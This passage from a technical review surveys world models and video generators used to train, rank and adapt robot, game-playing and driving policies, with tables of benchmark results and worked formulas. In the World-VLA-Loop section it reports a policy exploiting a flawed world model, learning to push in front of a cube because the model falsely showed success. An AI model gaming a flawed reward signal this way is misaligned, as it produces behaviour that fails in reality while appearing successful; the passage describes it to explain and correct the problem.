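| Domain | Recordings with actions | Video distance, Vid2World | Video distance, strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (the RT-1 collection) | 82,851 episodes for training | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* | 95 hours, including 8 for testing | 106.6 | 368.5 (DIAMOND) |
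| Outdoor navigation (the RECON collection) | 40 hours in nine places, a fifth of the videos for testing | 59.4 | 31.2 (Navigation World Model) |

The navigation comparison gives the competing model an advantage, because that model could predict a frame four seconds ahead directly, while Vid2World had to generate 16 frames in sequence. The datasets are small compared with internet video, but collecting 82,851 robot episodes for every new kitchen would be infeasible.

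The test clips came from the same collections as the training clips. For a harder test, Huang and colleagues gave the *Counter-Strike* version starting frames from *Valorant*, another shooting game. The picture degraded much faster than it did in *Counter-Strike*. It still responded to some commands (for example, a railing moved right when the player moved left), but the evidence is only sample frames, without scores. On robot video, an object in the gripper turned into one that was more common in the training data, a failure that is especially relevant to unfamiliar places.

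### Training data for rooms the robot has never worked in

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, used a video generator to produce examples for a humanoid robot, the Fourier GR-1, to imitate. The method has four steps:

1. Train the generator further on recordings of the robot. For the tests of new behaviours and rooms, these were 2,884 recordings of it picking up and placing objects in one laboratory.
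2. Give the generator a photograph of a scene and a written instruction, such as "water the flowers", and let it produce a video of the robot doing this.
3. Use an inverse model, trained on the same recordings, to infer the robot's commands from the generated frames.
4. Train a policy to imitate the commands.

The generator takes an instruction instead of individual actions, so it only has to show a successful movement that the real robot could copy, not predict what a clumsy movement would do. When Jang and colleagues replayed the inferred commands in a simulator, they found that most of the remaining problems came from the generated videos, not the inverse model.

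The resulting policies were compared with GR00T N1, an Nvidia robot policy trained only on the pick-and-place recordings. Each policy made ten attempts at each task.

| Test | Tasks | GR00T N1 | With generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| New behaviours in the familiar laboratory | 14 | 11.2% | 43.2% |
| Familiar and new behaviours in ten new environments | 13 | 0% | 28.5% |

The scores include partial credit. Picking up a tangerine earned half a point, and putting it in the bowl earned the other half. A policy that picked up the object in 57% of attempts and never finished a task would therefore also average 28.5%. Still, GR00T N1 scored zero in the new environments, even on pick-and-place tasks, so the generated videos clearly helped.

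This was not zero-shot transfer by the definition in this report. The robot made no trial movements in the new rooms, but its policy trained on videos that began with photographs of them, while GR00T N1 had no pictures of those rooms. The result is useful in practice because taking photographs requires much less effort than recording demonstrations, but it doesn't show that a robot could work in a room nobody had photographed.

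Generated data was also a poor substitute for real demonstrations when those were available. On four difficult tasks, including hammering and folding, GR00T N1 scored 37% with 10 to 25 real recordings per task. Adding 300 generated recordings per task raised that to about 46%, while using 100 real recordings per task and no generated ones gave 69%. In a simulated kitchen with 24 tasks, adding 240,000 generated examples to 7,200 real ones raised success from 49.6% to 57.6%. Generating the examples took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics cards.

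### Human video and unfamiliar objects

DreamGen relied on what a general video generator had already learned about objects. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) added 44,711 hours of first-person video of everyday tasks, in which people handle far more kinds of object than robots do in any existing dataset. The video had almost no usable action labels, so they inferred continuous latent actions, as in AdaWorld. They then replaced the model's action input with one for the target robot and trained the whole model further on that robot's recordings.

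DreamDojo was tested on recordings of a GR-1 robot handling objects that appeared in its human video but not in the robot's training data. The 2-billion-parameter DreamDojo had a squared pixel error about 10% to 12% lower than the same kind of model without human video. On one set of unfamiliar objects, pretraining on human video without actions did not improve PSNR (19.92, compared with 19.95 for no pretraining). Pretraining with latent actions inferred from the video raised it to 20.34, and pretraining with recorded hand poses raised it to 20.47.

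These are small differences in pixels, so Gao and colleagues also asked 12 volunteers to compare videos. For 50 samples, an image editor had replaced the laboratory background with surroundings like those in the human video. The volunteers preferred DreamDojo's physics to that of the model without human video in 62.5% of comparisons. A 14-billion-parameter DreamDojo beat the model without human video in 73.5% of comparisons, but it also beat the smaller DreamDojo in 72.5%, so much of its advantage probably came from size. The volunteers judged only which of two videos was better, so the one they preferred may still have been wrong.

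DreamDojo can also help a robot choose actions. It was tested in ten scenes where a robot had to pack fruit into a bag. Five versions of a policy each proposed a movement, DreamDojo predicted the results, and a separate network picked the most promising proposal. In the group of policies that differed most, this method raised the success rate by 17% over the best single version and nearly doubled it compared with choosing proposals at random. The robot was already familiar with fruit packing, so this is evidence about planning more than about transfer.

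### Practising inside the model

A policy that practises in a world model has to learn from its failures, but video models often show failed attempts as successes. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that the video model Cosmos-Predict 2 frequently showed the robot grasping an object when the real gripper had narrowly missed. Most robot datasets contain mainly successful attempts, so a model trained on them has few near misses to learn from.

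Their remedy was to record the near misses. For each task they collected roughly 50 successes and 50 failures, many of them off by only a small distance. They trained Cosmos-Predict 2 on these, after earlier training on 35,000 simulated recordings, and added an output that predicts whether the attempt has succeeded. A robot policy called OpenVLA-OFT then practised in the model. It made eight attempts in a group, and the reward r for each attempt became an advantage:

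advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

The sign of the advantage determines whether an attempt's actions become more or less likely, as in Dreamer 4's imagination training. Suppose all eight attempts would fail in reality, but the model shows one as a success. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The false success then gets an advantage of +2.6 and the other seven get −0.4 each, so the policy learns to repeat an attempt that would fail in reality.

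After practice, Liu and colleagues ran the policy on a real robot arm, added those attempts to the world model's training data, and repeated the practice with the improved model. Each figure in the table comes from 30 real attempts.

| Policy | Put a cup on a plate | Push a cube into a dustpan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| After practice in the first model | 36.7% | 40.0% |
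| After practice in the improved model | 50.0% | 53.3% |

The improvement over imitation is large. The second round added only four successes per task, which could be chance, but the videos suggest a real effect. In the first round, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube because the model wrongly rewarded this, a problem called model exploitation. The robot's real attempts gave the world model the examples it needed to correct the error.

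On six simulated tasks, practice in the learned model raised average success from 83% to 96%. Practice in the true simulator gave an average of about 99% over a larger set of tasks. The learned model was therefore nearly as good for practice as the true simulator, at least for short tasks it had trained on. Liu and colleagues left out the longer tasks because the model's images became too blurred beyond about 300 frames.

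When the world model was trained without near misses, its videos showed the correct outcome in only 54% of real-robot test cases, down from 90%. The tests took place in the laboratory where the training data was collected, with the objects in random positions. Researchers would probably need recordings from a new room, including failures, before they could safely train a policy in a model of it.

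### Ranking policies before real trials

Scoring policies is less demanding in one respect, because a developer choosing between two policies only needs to know which is better. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. They trained Google's Veo 2 video generator further on robot recordings to predict what four cameras would show, given the current images and the robot's planned poses. A policy then chose its movements based on the generated images, for eight seconds at a time, and people judged whether it had succeeded.

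One of their measures is the mean maximum rank violation. If Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and there are n policies:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [1 if the model puts i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0]

Suppose three policies actually succeed 60%, 50% and 20% of the time, and the model predicts 30%, 35% and 10%. The model has swapped the top two, whose actual success rates differ by 0.1, so the score is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. Predictions that are all too low don't raise the score if the order is right.

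The first test covered eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five familiar tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its success rates correlated with the real ones but were consistently lower.

To create unfamiliar scenes, the researchers used an image editor to change the overhead picture and another version of Veo to generate the other three views. The changes were a coloured cloth behind the objects, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, and a new object to pick up. The researchers then built the same scenes with real props. For the policy that had done best in familiar scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that new objects would reduce performance the most, followed by new backgrounds and then toys. The rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation with real success rates was 0.86, though both figures come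 from only a few conditions.

Across the five policies compared under each change, the simulator's predictions were best for new backgrounds and distractions. New objects were harder, partly because every policy did badly with them, which left little difference to detect. Veo also had trouble when the gripper touched small objects, and in one video an extra object appeared from nowhere. The simulator was therefore least informative about new objects, where the policies most needed testing. It did reveal one cause of failure. The best policy often reached for a familiar object instead of the new one it had been told to pick up.

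DreamDojo's predictions correlated even more closely with real results on fruit packing. Across 20 scenes of about 80 seconds each, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.995 and the rank violation was 0.003. But its predicted success rates were often too high because it did not reproduce subtle failures, while Veo's were too low, so neither simulator's success rates can replace real ones. The policies Gao and colleagues compared also came from different stages of training. Huang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with Vid2World, which correctly reflected the gaps between three policies for closing a drawer, using 50 simulated attempts for each. Choosing between two finished policies with similar success rates is harder and more useful than telling an untrained policy from a finished one.

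Choromanski and colleagues also looked for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot touched a person's hand while grabbing a block, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. Both happened again when the researchers recreated the scenes with props. They published examples but did not report how many predicted dangers failed to appear in reality or how many real dangers the simulator missed.

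### Task success and picture quality

Researchers can also score a model by how much it helps an agent. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) connected a range of image and video models to the same planning procedure, in which an agent compares the predicted results of several plans and replans as it goes. The tasks included identifying a partly hidden object (551 trials), finding the spot where a photograph was taken (144 trials) and moving objects with a simulated arm. All the tests ran in simulators. For the navigation tasks, the data used to adapt the models included none of the test scenes.

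The table shows results for an agent run by a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters. None of the video models had extra training for the benchmark.

| Video model added to the agent | Parameters | Hidden object identified | Photograph's location reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.3% | 35.4% |
| Navigation World Model | 1 billion | 57.4% | 40.3% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.5 billion | 57.7% | 40.3% |
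| LTX-Video | 2 billion | 56.1% | 36.8% |
| Hunyuan | 13 billion | 57.7% | 36.1% |

Every model helped with hidden objects, but the largest was no better than the others. In navigation, using Hunyuan's predictions led to only one more success in 144 trials than using no model. To choose where to turn, an agent needs a prediction that shows the right corridor. Zhang and colleagues found that good pictures did not guarantee success, and that accurate response to controls mattered more.

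They also trained some generators further on simulator recordings that included actions. With this version of Stable Video Diffusion, a simple rule-based agent's success rate at reaching the photograph's location rose from 2.1% to 20.8%. With Wan 2.1, which has over nine times as many parameters and received the same kind of extra training, the rate was 22.9%. Across the benchmark, adding data with actions improved results more than switching to a better generator, and letting the agent simulate more plans also helped. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that testing whether a model ranks policies correctly and supports reliable decisions is more informative than measuring pixel accuracy.

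### Rare events on the road

Driving companies are especially interested in generated scenes because dangerous events are rare in recordings of real traffic. In February 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo (2026) announced a simulator called the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3 and generates both camera images and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* describes scenes with elephants, tornadoes and flooded streets. According to Particle.news' *Waymo Debuts AI World Model to Build Interactive 3D Driving Worlds*, engineers can control the car's actions, the layout of roads and traffic, the weather and the time of day. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo expects the simulator to help it expand into more markets.

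Creating a rare event is different from predicting how it will unfold. If e is a type of event, the overall chance of a crash is:

P(crash) = Σₑ P(e) × P(crash | e, driving policy)

A generator can produce a scene with an elephant on request, but we can't tell from that how often a car will meet one. It also doesn't guarantee a correct estimate of how likely a car with a given driving policy is to crash when it meets one, which depends on how the elephant moves, how other drivers react and how well the tyres grip.

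Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes for an obstacle 25 metres away on a flooded street. With a friction coefficient of 0.35, it needs about 33 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at around 7 metres per second. If the simulator draws the water perfectly but uses a dry-road coefficient of 0.7, the simulated car stops after about 16 metres, and a policy that would have crashed passes the test.

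In one of Waymo's published simulations, its driving software avoids a vehicle coming the wrong way. The simulation follows a real event at first, then switches to generated camera and lidar data. No recording shows how the other driver would have responded to the Waymo vehicle's new movements, so although the generated continuation looks realistic, the example can't show that it is accurate.

The public evidence for Waymo's simulator appears to consist mainly of examples. A stronger test would start simulations just before real near misses, give them the car's recorded actions, and compare the simulated outcomes with the real ones. Another would check whether versions of the driving software that do worse in simulation also do worse on the road, as the Veo study did for robots. Waymo may have run such tests privately.

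Some uses need less accurate prediction. If the software fails to detect a generated elephant, engineers have found a possible weakness that they can investigate with other data, even if the simulator gets the elephant's next movements wrong. A safe result is harder to check, because it depends on the simulator having predicted the whole encounter correctly.

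## Adapting a world model to a new environment

A simulator that uses dry-road friction for a flooded street will keep making the same error until it is updated with evidence from a wet road. One hard stop would provide most of the evidence needed, because the friction coefficient can be estimated from the braking distance. A planner that has the true MDP doesn't need this evidence. Other agents have to gather it by interacting with the environment, and the number of interactions they need depends on what has changed and on their prior knowledge.

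Suppose somebody scrambles the four direction buttons in the key-and-door game. An agent that knows each button still moves it one square in a different direction can learn the new controls with three presses in open space, since the fourth button must move it in the remaining direction. An agent that treats every square as a separate case has to try all four buttons on each of 100 squares, which takes 400 presses. Measuring how often moves fail on a slippery floor takes longer. If a share p of moves fail, an estimate of p from n moves has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.1, that is 3 percentage points after 100 moves and 1 point after 900.

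A world model can use new experience in three main ways.

| Method | Data it needs | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of the weights | Repeated examples of each new rule, and computation during use | The model memorises a few examples or loses older abilities |
| Estimating physical parameters | A few observations that depend on the parameter | No value of the parameter describes the change |
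| Context transitions for a frozen model | Informative examples from the new environment, and earlier training on many sets of rules | The model misreads the examples, or they come from the wrong environment |

### Estimating a few numbers

Parameter estimation keeps the form of the rules fixed and adjusts only constants such as friction or mass, so it needs little data. The constants can also be learned descriptors instead of named quantities. Yan and colleagues mention a recent system, PhysiCalWorld, that learns physics descriptors by predicting latent states.

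The method fails when the environment changes in a way that the constants can't describe. If the blue key now opens the yellow door, no friction coefficient will explain it, but the estimation procedure will still return a number. Several sets of constants may also fit the same observations. A pendulum's period depends only on the ratio of its length to gravity, so a pendulum half as long under half the gravity swings at the same rate. A model that confuses the two would still predict the swing correctly, but it would predict the wrong speed for a dropped ball.

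### Training during play

Further training can in principle teach a model any rule. Onoda and colleagues measured how much experience this takes. In 20 of the ARC-AGI-3 games, they identified 69 recurring rules, such as a tile rotating any object placed on it. They counted each occurrence of a rule as one exposure and scored predictions only on the cells that the rule changed. They considered a rule learned once the model's average accuracy over all exposures so far reached 70% and stayed there.

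WARC is a transformer with 35 million parameters that predicts the next frame from the last three frames and actions. It was pretrained on recordings of people playing other games. In a new game, it predicted each frame before seeing it, then took 20 training steps on a mixture of recent transitions and older ones, which were included to reduce forgetting.

WARC learned about a fifth of the rules within 10 exposures, half within 36, and 62% within 100. An exposure is a move where the rule applies, so if a rule applies once every 50 moves, 36 exposures take 1,800 moves.

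| Version of WARC | Average accuracy up to exposure 100 | Rules never learned |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then trained during play | 73.8% | 31.4% |
| Trained during play only | 36.8% | 75.8% |
| Pretrained, with a recurrent memory instead of further training | 23.8% | 85.5% |
| Pretrained and frozen | 18.4% | 95.7% |

The model therefore needed both pretraining and further training, and the further training had to include examples of each rule. When Onoda and colleagues left one rule's transitions out of the training during play, accuracy on that rule stayed close to the frozen model's.

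After training on one recording, WARC could predict moves from positions that the recording had not shown, so it had done more than memorise. It was less reliable for moves in new directions and clicks on new objects, which means it had often learned something narrower than the actual rule.

A low-rank update, which changes fewer weights by adding a small correction to each layer, worked nearly as well as full training. It reached 72.2% average accuracy and was slightly better than full training over the first ten exposures. Yan and colleagues describe a system called CLAW that needs no training steps at deployment, because a network generates the low-rank update directly from new transitions.

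### Supplying examples to a frozen model

In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan and colleagues left the weights alone and gave the model up to 256 context transitions. Each one is a record of a frame, an action and the next frame. The model predicts the result of a new action in five steps:

1. An encoder E turns each image into 128 features.
2. A second network combines the two images and the action in each record into a memory token: mᵢ = T(oᵢ, aᵢ, o′ᵢ).
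3. A third network combines the current frame and the proposed action into a query: q = Q(E(o), a).
4. Cross-attention compares the query with every memory token and takes a weighted average, in which better matches count for more.
5. A predictor estimates the features of the next frame from the query and this average.

For step 4, suppose the proposed action is "up" and there are three records: "up" moved the agent left, "left" moved it down, and "wait" did nothing. If their match scores are 3, 1 and 0, the weights are proportional to e³, e¹ and e⁰, which gives 84%, 11% and 4%. The prediction then depends mostly on the record of "up". The tokens contain no information about their order, so shuffling the records does not change the prediction.

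Training teaches the model to use the records. For each example, the program picks a set of rules and collects between 0 and 256 transitions by pressing buttons at random. The model must then predict the result of a separate action under the same rules. The loss is the squared error in the predicted features, plus the SIGReg penalty from LeWorldModel. Since "up" does different things under different rules and the frame doesn't show which rules apply, the model can't store one answer in its weights and can reduce its error only by inferring the rules from the records.

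In MechanismGrid, the model trained on nine rules, including rotated controls, a wind blowing south and walls that make the agent bounce. It was tested on ten unseen pairs of rules, such as rotated controls with wind. Accuracy rose from 31.6% with no records to 69.3% with 256. In KeyDoor, it rose from 23.2% to 94.4% on unseen combinations. KeyDoor's training included some combinations as well as single rules, which may partly explain the better result. It also used labels, taken from the images, for the agent's position and keys.

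The model also handled some rule settings that were absent from its training. With controls rotated by 90 degrees, its accuracy was 98.9%, compared with 71.2% for a method that looked up the most similar record. Results were weaker when a force was stronger than any in training. In a task with a moving mass, the model had to pick the correct next image from 64 candidates, and 256 records raised its accuracy from 11.7% to only 32.9%.

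More pretraining made the same records more useful in both KeyDoor and MechanismGrid. From the smallest to the largest training budget, the benefit of 256 records over none grew by 75.7 percentage points in KeyDoor and 34.5 points in MechanismGrid.

All of these rules concern how the agent moves. Even in KeyDoor, the right key always opens the door, so the experiments don't show whether a frozen model could learn from context that the keys have been swapped.

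### What the records have to contain

Yan and colleagues then altered the records but kept the models and the test questions the same. The table gives results for unseen pairs of rules in MechanismGrid, including how often a planner using the model reached its goal within 28 moves.

| Context | Prediction accuracy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| 256 records, same rules and layout | 69.1% | 42.3% |
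| Same rules, different layout | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| Different rules, same layout | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Actions moved to the wrong records | 40.2% | 7.4% |
| One record repeated 256 times | 36.8% | 8.2% |

Records from another layout were just as useful for prediction, so the model had learned something about the rules and not only about particular squares. Records made under different rules led to worse predictions than no records at all. A robot that carries its context from one room to another could therefore do worse than one with no context, unless it detects that the old records no longer apply.

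Adapting a model with correct records can raise its overall accuracy while making it worse at predicting the moves that a new rule affects. One unseen rule was a gate that blocks sideways moves on even-numbered rows. Training had included gates on odd rows and on columns. With 256 records, overall accuracy under the new rule rose from 66.8% to 87.3%. But on moves that the gate should have blocked, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 0.4%, because the model predicted that the agent would pass through. About one test question in eight involved such a move. If the records contained a similar share, around 30 of the 256 showed the gate blocking a move, so the model probably had evidence of the rule but failed to use it.

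### Better prediction without better navigation

Yan and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to search for navigation actions, with a small network that estimated how far each predicted state was from the goal. In MechanismGrid, the benefit of context for navigation rose with the training budget to a peak of 45.9 percentage points, then fell to 26.6 at the largest budget. The benefit for prediction accuracy stayed close to its peak.

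To find the cause, Yan and colleagues matched each prediction to the nearest real state and used true distances in place of the distance network. In KeyDoor, success then reached nearly 100% at the larger budgets, which showed that the predictions had been good enough but the planner had been scoring them badly. In MechanismGrid, the decline remained. Extra training had kept lowering the error on familiar rules while raising it on unseen pairs, which they call compositional overfitting. The training loss would not have revealed this, because it was still falling.

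### Recognising an environment or learning it

A frozen model can use context in two different ways, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, call environment recognition and environment learning. Let C be the context and q the recent observations together with the next action. In recognition, the model has a stored set of predictions for each training environment e and uses the context to decide which environment it is in:

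p(o′ | q, C) = Σₑ p(e | q, C) · pₑ(o′ | q)

In learning, it estimates the result from the context itself:

p(o′ | q, C) = p(q, o′ | C) / p(q | C)

This is the share of times that o′ followed q. If the model has trained on both the yellow-key and the blue-key versions of the game, it only needs to recognize which one it is in. But if the door now needs both keys, neither version it learned is right, and more evidence won't make recognition work. A model that learns from the context can record that the door opened only when the agent held both keys.

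Wang and colleagues prove limits on the error of each method after T context transitions. The limit for recognition includes the difference between the new environment and the closest one in training, which doesn't shrink as T grows. The limit for learning, with probability 1 − δ, is:

√(2|O||S||A| ln(4|O|/δ)) / √T

|O|, |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions. Four times as much context halves the limit. For the key-and-door game, with 400 states, 400 images, five actions and δ = 0.05, the limit drops to 0.1 only after about 1.7 billion transitions. Yet the game's whole table has at most 2,000 rows, each with a certain outcome, so 2,000 well-chosen transitions would fill it. The formula is useful for comparing the two methods but not for predicting how much data a real system needs.

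Their experiments support the distinction. In one, a cart balances a pole in settings that differ in gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, and the pole's length. A model trained on four settings did well on those four and much worse on others. A model trained on 8,000 widely varied settings did best on unseen ones, but needed more than ten steps of context to overtake the first model. An early version of the four-setting model handled unseen settings better than the fully trained version, which suggests that long training on a few environments tends to make a model rely on its weights.

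Wang and colleagues also built L2World, an image-based model that can use contexts of 10,000 steps because it updates a compact memory instead of comparing every frame with every other. They trained versions of it on equal amounts of maze video and tested their one-step predictions in unseen mazes, measured by PSNR (higher is better).

| Training data | 1 step of context | 100 steps | 10,000 steps |
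|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 mazes, long recordings | 16.4 | 23.2 | 24.7 |
| 32,000 mazes, short recordings | 18.5 | 19.6 | 20.3 |
| 128 mazes, long recordings | 17.5 | 21.0 | 21.5 |

Both varied mazes and long recordings were necessary. The version with the best final score was the worst after one step, so a zero-shot test would have ranked it last. However, much of what a model learns from context in a maze is probably the layout, so this is weaker evidence about adapting to new rules than the cart-pole experiment.

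Further training can damage a model's ability to use long contexts. Wang and colleagues continued training L2World on 40,000 recordings of simulated homes, each 2,000 steps long. In unseen homes, the resulting model scored 25.4 with 1,000 steps of context but 23.9 with 10,000. When they used only 5,000 such recordings, the score still rose slightly as the context grew. The model seems to have partly lost the ability because the new recordings never required it.

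The variety of training environments may also explain why WARC's recurrent memory failed while Yan and colleagues' frozen models succeeded. WARC trained on only 16 or 17 games at a time. Onoda and colleagues leave open whether training on many more games would let a frozen model learn new rules from context.

### People and AI systems in small unfamiliar worlds

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which examples the model received. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents WorldTest, a protocol that lets the learner choose its own. The learner first explores a world without rewards for as long as it likes, and can reset it at any time. The researchers then test the learner in a modified version of that world.

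AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of growing plants. Each world has three tests, for a total of 129:

- Fill in the hidden part of a final frame by choosing from six options.
- Notice when one of the rules changes.
- Reach a given arrangement of part of the grid.

People scored 90.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9%, the highest of the AI models tested, and OpenAI's o3 scored 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best at planning (55.8%) and worst at noticing changed rules (19.8%). Newer models may do better.

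The human score is the 80th percentile among the roughly 20 people who attempted each problem, so it doesn't describe an average person. Warrier and colleagues used that percentile to exclude people who made little effort. Each AI model had one attempt and received the grid as text. A program that pressed buttons at random reached the planning goal within 1,000 steps 39.9% of the time, more often than any model except Claude Opus 4.6, so some of the planning tests require little understanding.

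Differences in how people and models explored may partly explain the gap. Resets and waiting each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions, but the two together made up less than 7% for each of the five models in the main study. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people also tended to repeat their earlier moves with one small change, which isolates the effect of that change.

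But poor exploration can't be the whole explanation. Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5% of the worlds' rules while exploring, compared with 92.5% for people, yet scored only 25.6%. Models often kept their original theory when the test contradicted it. This is a problem for language models that explore a world and then write its rules as code, since they need to revise the code when a prediction fails.

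### The price of not having the rules

Comparing an agent's scores with and without the true rules shows how much not knowing them lowers its score. *ExplorationBench* (2026) makes this comparison by testing ten AI systems over four rounds of exploration in unfamiliar worlds, and also testing them with the complete rules supplied before or after exploring.

Onoda and colleagues made a similar comparison in ARC-AGI-3, using an agent that explores by choosing actions with unfamiliar results. They varied only the world model that predicted those results, and gave each agent 1,000 actions per game. The efficiency score runs from 0 to 100 and compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people need.

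| World model | First level completed | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.17 |
| WARC, frozen | 32% | 0.21 |
| WARC, trained during play | 46% | 0.52 |
| True next frames from the game | 61% | 1.44 |

Training during play closed about half the gap in completed levels. Some of the remaining gap comes from actions WARC took before it had learned the rules and from errors it never corrected.

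The low score in the last row has a different cause. The program had the game's true transitions but not its reward, so it could predict the effect of any action but had no information about the goal. It completed no levels in four of the 20 games. A planner with the full MDP would also have the reward.

An agent with an accurate world model would still need enough search to use it well. Warrier and colleagues gave a simple program the true rules of every AutumnBench world, and it did worse than people on all three kinds of test. When planning, the program looked at most ten moves ahead, and many of the worlds also involve chance.
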